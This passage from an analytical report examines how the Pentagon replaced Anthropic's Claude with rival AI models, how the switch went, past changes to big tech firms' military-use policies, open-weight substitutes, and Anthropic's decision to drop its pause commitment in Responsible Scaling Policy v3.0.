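| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil | 185 |
| 10 September | Michael says 90% of classified use has moved | 195 |
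| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, gave the March estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported the August step in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

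Getting approvals and reworking what had been built around the model took longer than installing a new one, which a source close to Palantir called "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build parts of Maven and had to rebuild some of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, expected certification of a replacement to take 12 to 18 months. The Department was much faster than that but missed its own 180-day deadline.

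Contractors may have found it harder to replace Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest to remove those products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could ignore the order for now, according to a New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

The May agreements widened the choice of suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and says the Department wants to avoid "AI vendor lock". Breaking Defense reported that the first announcement listed seven companies and that Oracle joined later the same day. The eight are not equal substitutes for Claude, because Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing and Reflection had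 not yet released a model.

Smaller companies also saw an opportunity. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Start-ups often exaggerate demand, but the effect is plausible because other companies have more reason to build a replacement when the main supplier leaves. This means s can rise over time.

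### How well the replacements worked

Users were unhappy with the switch from Claude at first. In March, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. One contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others were delaying the switch, hoping the two sides would settle.

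These complaints came only weeks after the break, before most of the replacements were in place, so they are better evidence of the difficulty of changing tools than of the final result. A less obvious problem, Kahn pointed out, is that users who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will keep checking for its mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

By autumn, officials and suppliers were calling the replacement of Claude a success. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Department had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had an obvious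 reason to call the switch painless. Michael had been just as positive in September and was no more neutral.

A comparison of the models on the same military tasks would be better evidence than either set of remarks. Warren asked Hegseth in July what tests of this kind the Department runs. Until it publishes results, the safest conclusion is that the replacements work well enough for the Department to do without Claude in most of its systems.

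If Sankar is right, his account weakens one of Anthropic's arguments and one of the government's, because a refusal with no operational impact neither stops the customer nor does much to endanger its operations.

### Permitted work and refused work

Rivals took over intelligence analysis, programming and planning, which Anthropic had been willing to support. Anthropic refused only uses that crossed its two red lines, and the Department said it had no interest in crossing them. The record therefore shows that rivals will take the contract, but not that any of them has supplied a model for a use Anthropic refused.

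s probably differs between surveillance and weapons. OpenAI's amended contract bans intentional surveillance of Americans, so an agency that wanted it might have to look elsewhere. Substitution is more likely for weapons, because OpenAI's clause has a condition that Anthropic's ban lacked. Too little is known about xAI's terms to say whether it would supply either use.

The Department also had a model throughout the seven-month changeover, because it kept using Claude while it installed the others. The last row of the first table therefore does not describe this case.

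The National Security Agency is the best example of a customer that did not want a substitute. According to the New York Times report, senior officials at the agency argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, and the agency kept using it despite the ban. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former senior official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

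That may overstate Mythos's lead, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking tasks. But an agency in the middle of important tests has good reason not to switch models, even if a similar one exists. A developer's refusal is therefore likely to matter most when its model is clearly the best at a task, or when the customer has already built its work around that model.

### Military policies since 2018

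Another company also replaced Google after it withdrew from a military project. In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Palantir took over much of the work, so the Pentagon still got its system without Google's staff. Palantir's Maven system later included Claude.

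Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The change came two weeks after President Trump returned to office, which may suggest a political motive, but Google had been returning to defence work for years, and removing the pledge was one of the last steps. In 2022, under President Biden, it had won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

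OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Customer demand explains this change better than competition from other AI developers, none of which had yet put a model on classified networks. Microsoft was already giving the Pentagon access to OpenAI's models, so the old ban had only kept OpenAI from supplying them directly.

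In November 2024, Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to US defence agencies and their contractors. Llama's licence had banned military use. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had used an older Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes. Meta said the researchers had no permission. The ban had held back the American companies that respected it but had not stopped the Chinese researchers. Meta argued that American open models should become the world standard, which suited its business.

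These changes and Anthropic's first sales to military customers all came within about a year. The timing is consistent with each company fearing that it would lose business to the others, but also with all of them responding to the war in Ukraine, rising concern about China and a friendlier view of defence work in Silicon Valley. Competition between companies probably sped up the later changes more than the first. The executives mostly cite competition between countries, which is a more respectable reason to give than wanting the same contracts as a rival.

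### Open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, the customer does not need to find a competitor willing to supply what the developer refused. For any task the model can already do, such as matching location files to names, s is close to 1 and will stay there.

A refusal by the leading developers may delay an agency's use of AI for harder tasks. The AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tests. If an agency needs a skill that only the newest closed models have, and every company selling them refuses, it may have to wait that long for an open model. It also needs suitable hardware, staff who can run the model, and security approval. These obstacles are smaller for the Department, which according to Sankar already uses Nemotron, than for a local police force.

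Grogan counts this independence from suppliers as an advantage for governments, but everyone else gets it too, including foreign armies. According to the New York Times report, the US government's new reviews of powerful models exempt open ones. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption may exist because Washington cannot make Chinese developers submit their models for review. Still, the policy puts the tightest controls on American closed models and leaves out the easiest substitutes for them.

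### The pause Anthropic gave up

Anthropic itself accepted a version of the substitution argument on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, took effect that day. Under the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that promise in the new version.

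The policy argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage PC Gamer quoted. The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

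In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He credited the company for saying so openly, which he thought better than breaking the promise silently or changing the policy just before a release. His objection is serious because a company under commercial pressure can usually find a reasonable argument for continuing, and the old promise was meant for that situation.

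Anthropic could drop the pause and keep its red lines without contradicting itself. A pause is meant to lower a risk to the whole world, so it achieves little if other developers create the same risk a few months later. Anthropic could also lose its place among the leading companies by pausing. It lost one large customer over the red lines, and the moral case for the surveillance ban does not depend on what rivals do.

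But the reasoning behind the new policy leaves out how one company's promise can influence others. GovAI notes that such safety frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Voluntary commitments therefore helped to produce rules that bind competitors too. Anthropic might have done more to shape such rules by keeping its pause commitment, although a promise it no longer expected to keep would not have persuaded legislators for long.

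### Rivals that shared the red lines

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had adopted the same two limits, and said that several other leading developers generally shared its red lines. It asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

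OpenAI gave up little by making these statements, and it made them while taking over Anthropic's business. It would also have looked less like the company that gave in if every developer had accepted its terms. The surveillance amendment three days later is better evidence of a shared norm, because OpenAI reopened a signed contract to get it. Users and staff could point to a competitor that had just refused, which probably made the first version harder to defend.

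A refusal prevents more when it also leads rivals to tighten their terms. Suppose s is 0.9, and a refusal leads the rival that steps in to rule out a quarter of what it would otherwise have supplied. The refusal then prevents 10% directly and another 22.5% through the rival's stricter terms, about a third in all. Nobody can measure the real figure for OpenAI's amendment, because the company says it held these red lines from the start.

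Anthropic's exclusion may also have discouraged its rivals from insisting on similar restrictions. All eight companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use", and none has publicly insisted on a flat ban on autonomous weapons. Employees have also had less influence than in 2018. On the day before Anthropic's deadline, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI published a letter urging their leaders to refuse the Department's demands. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department the next day, and Google signed one two months later.
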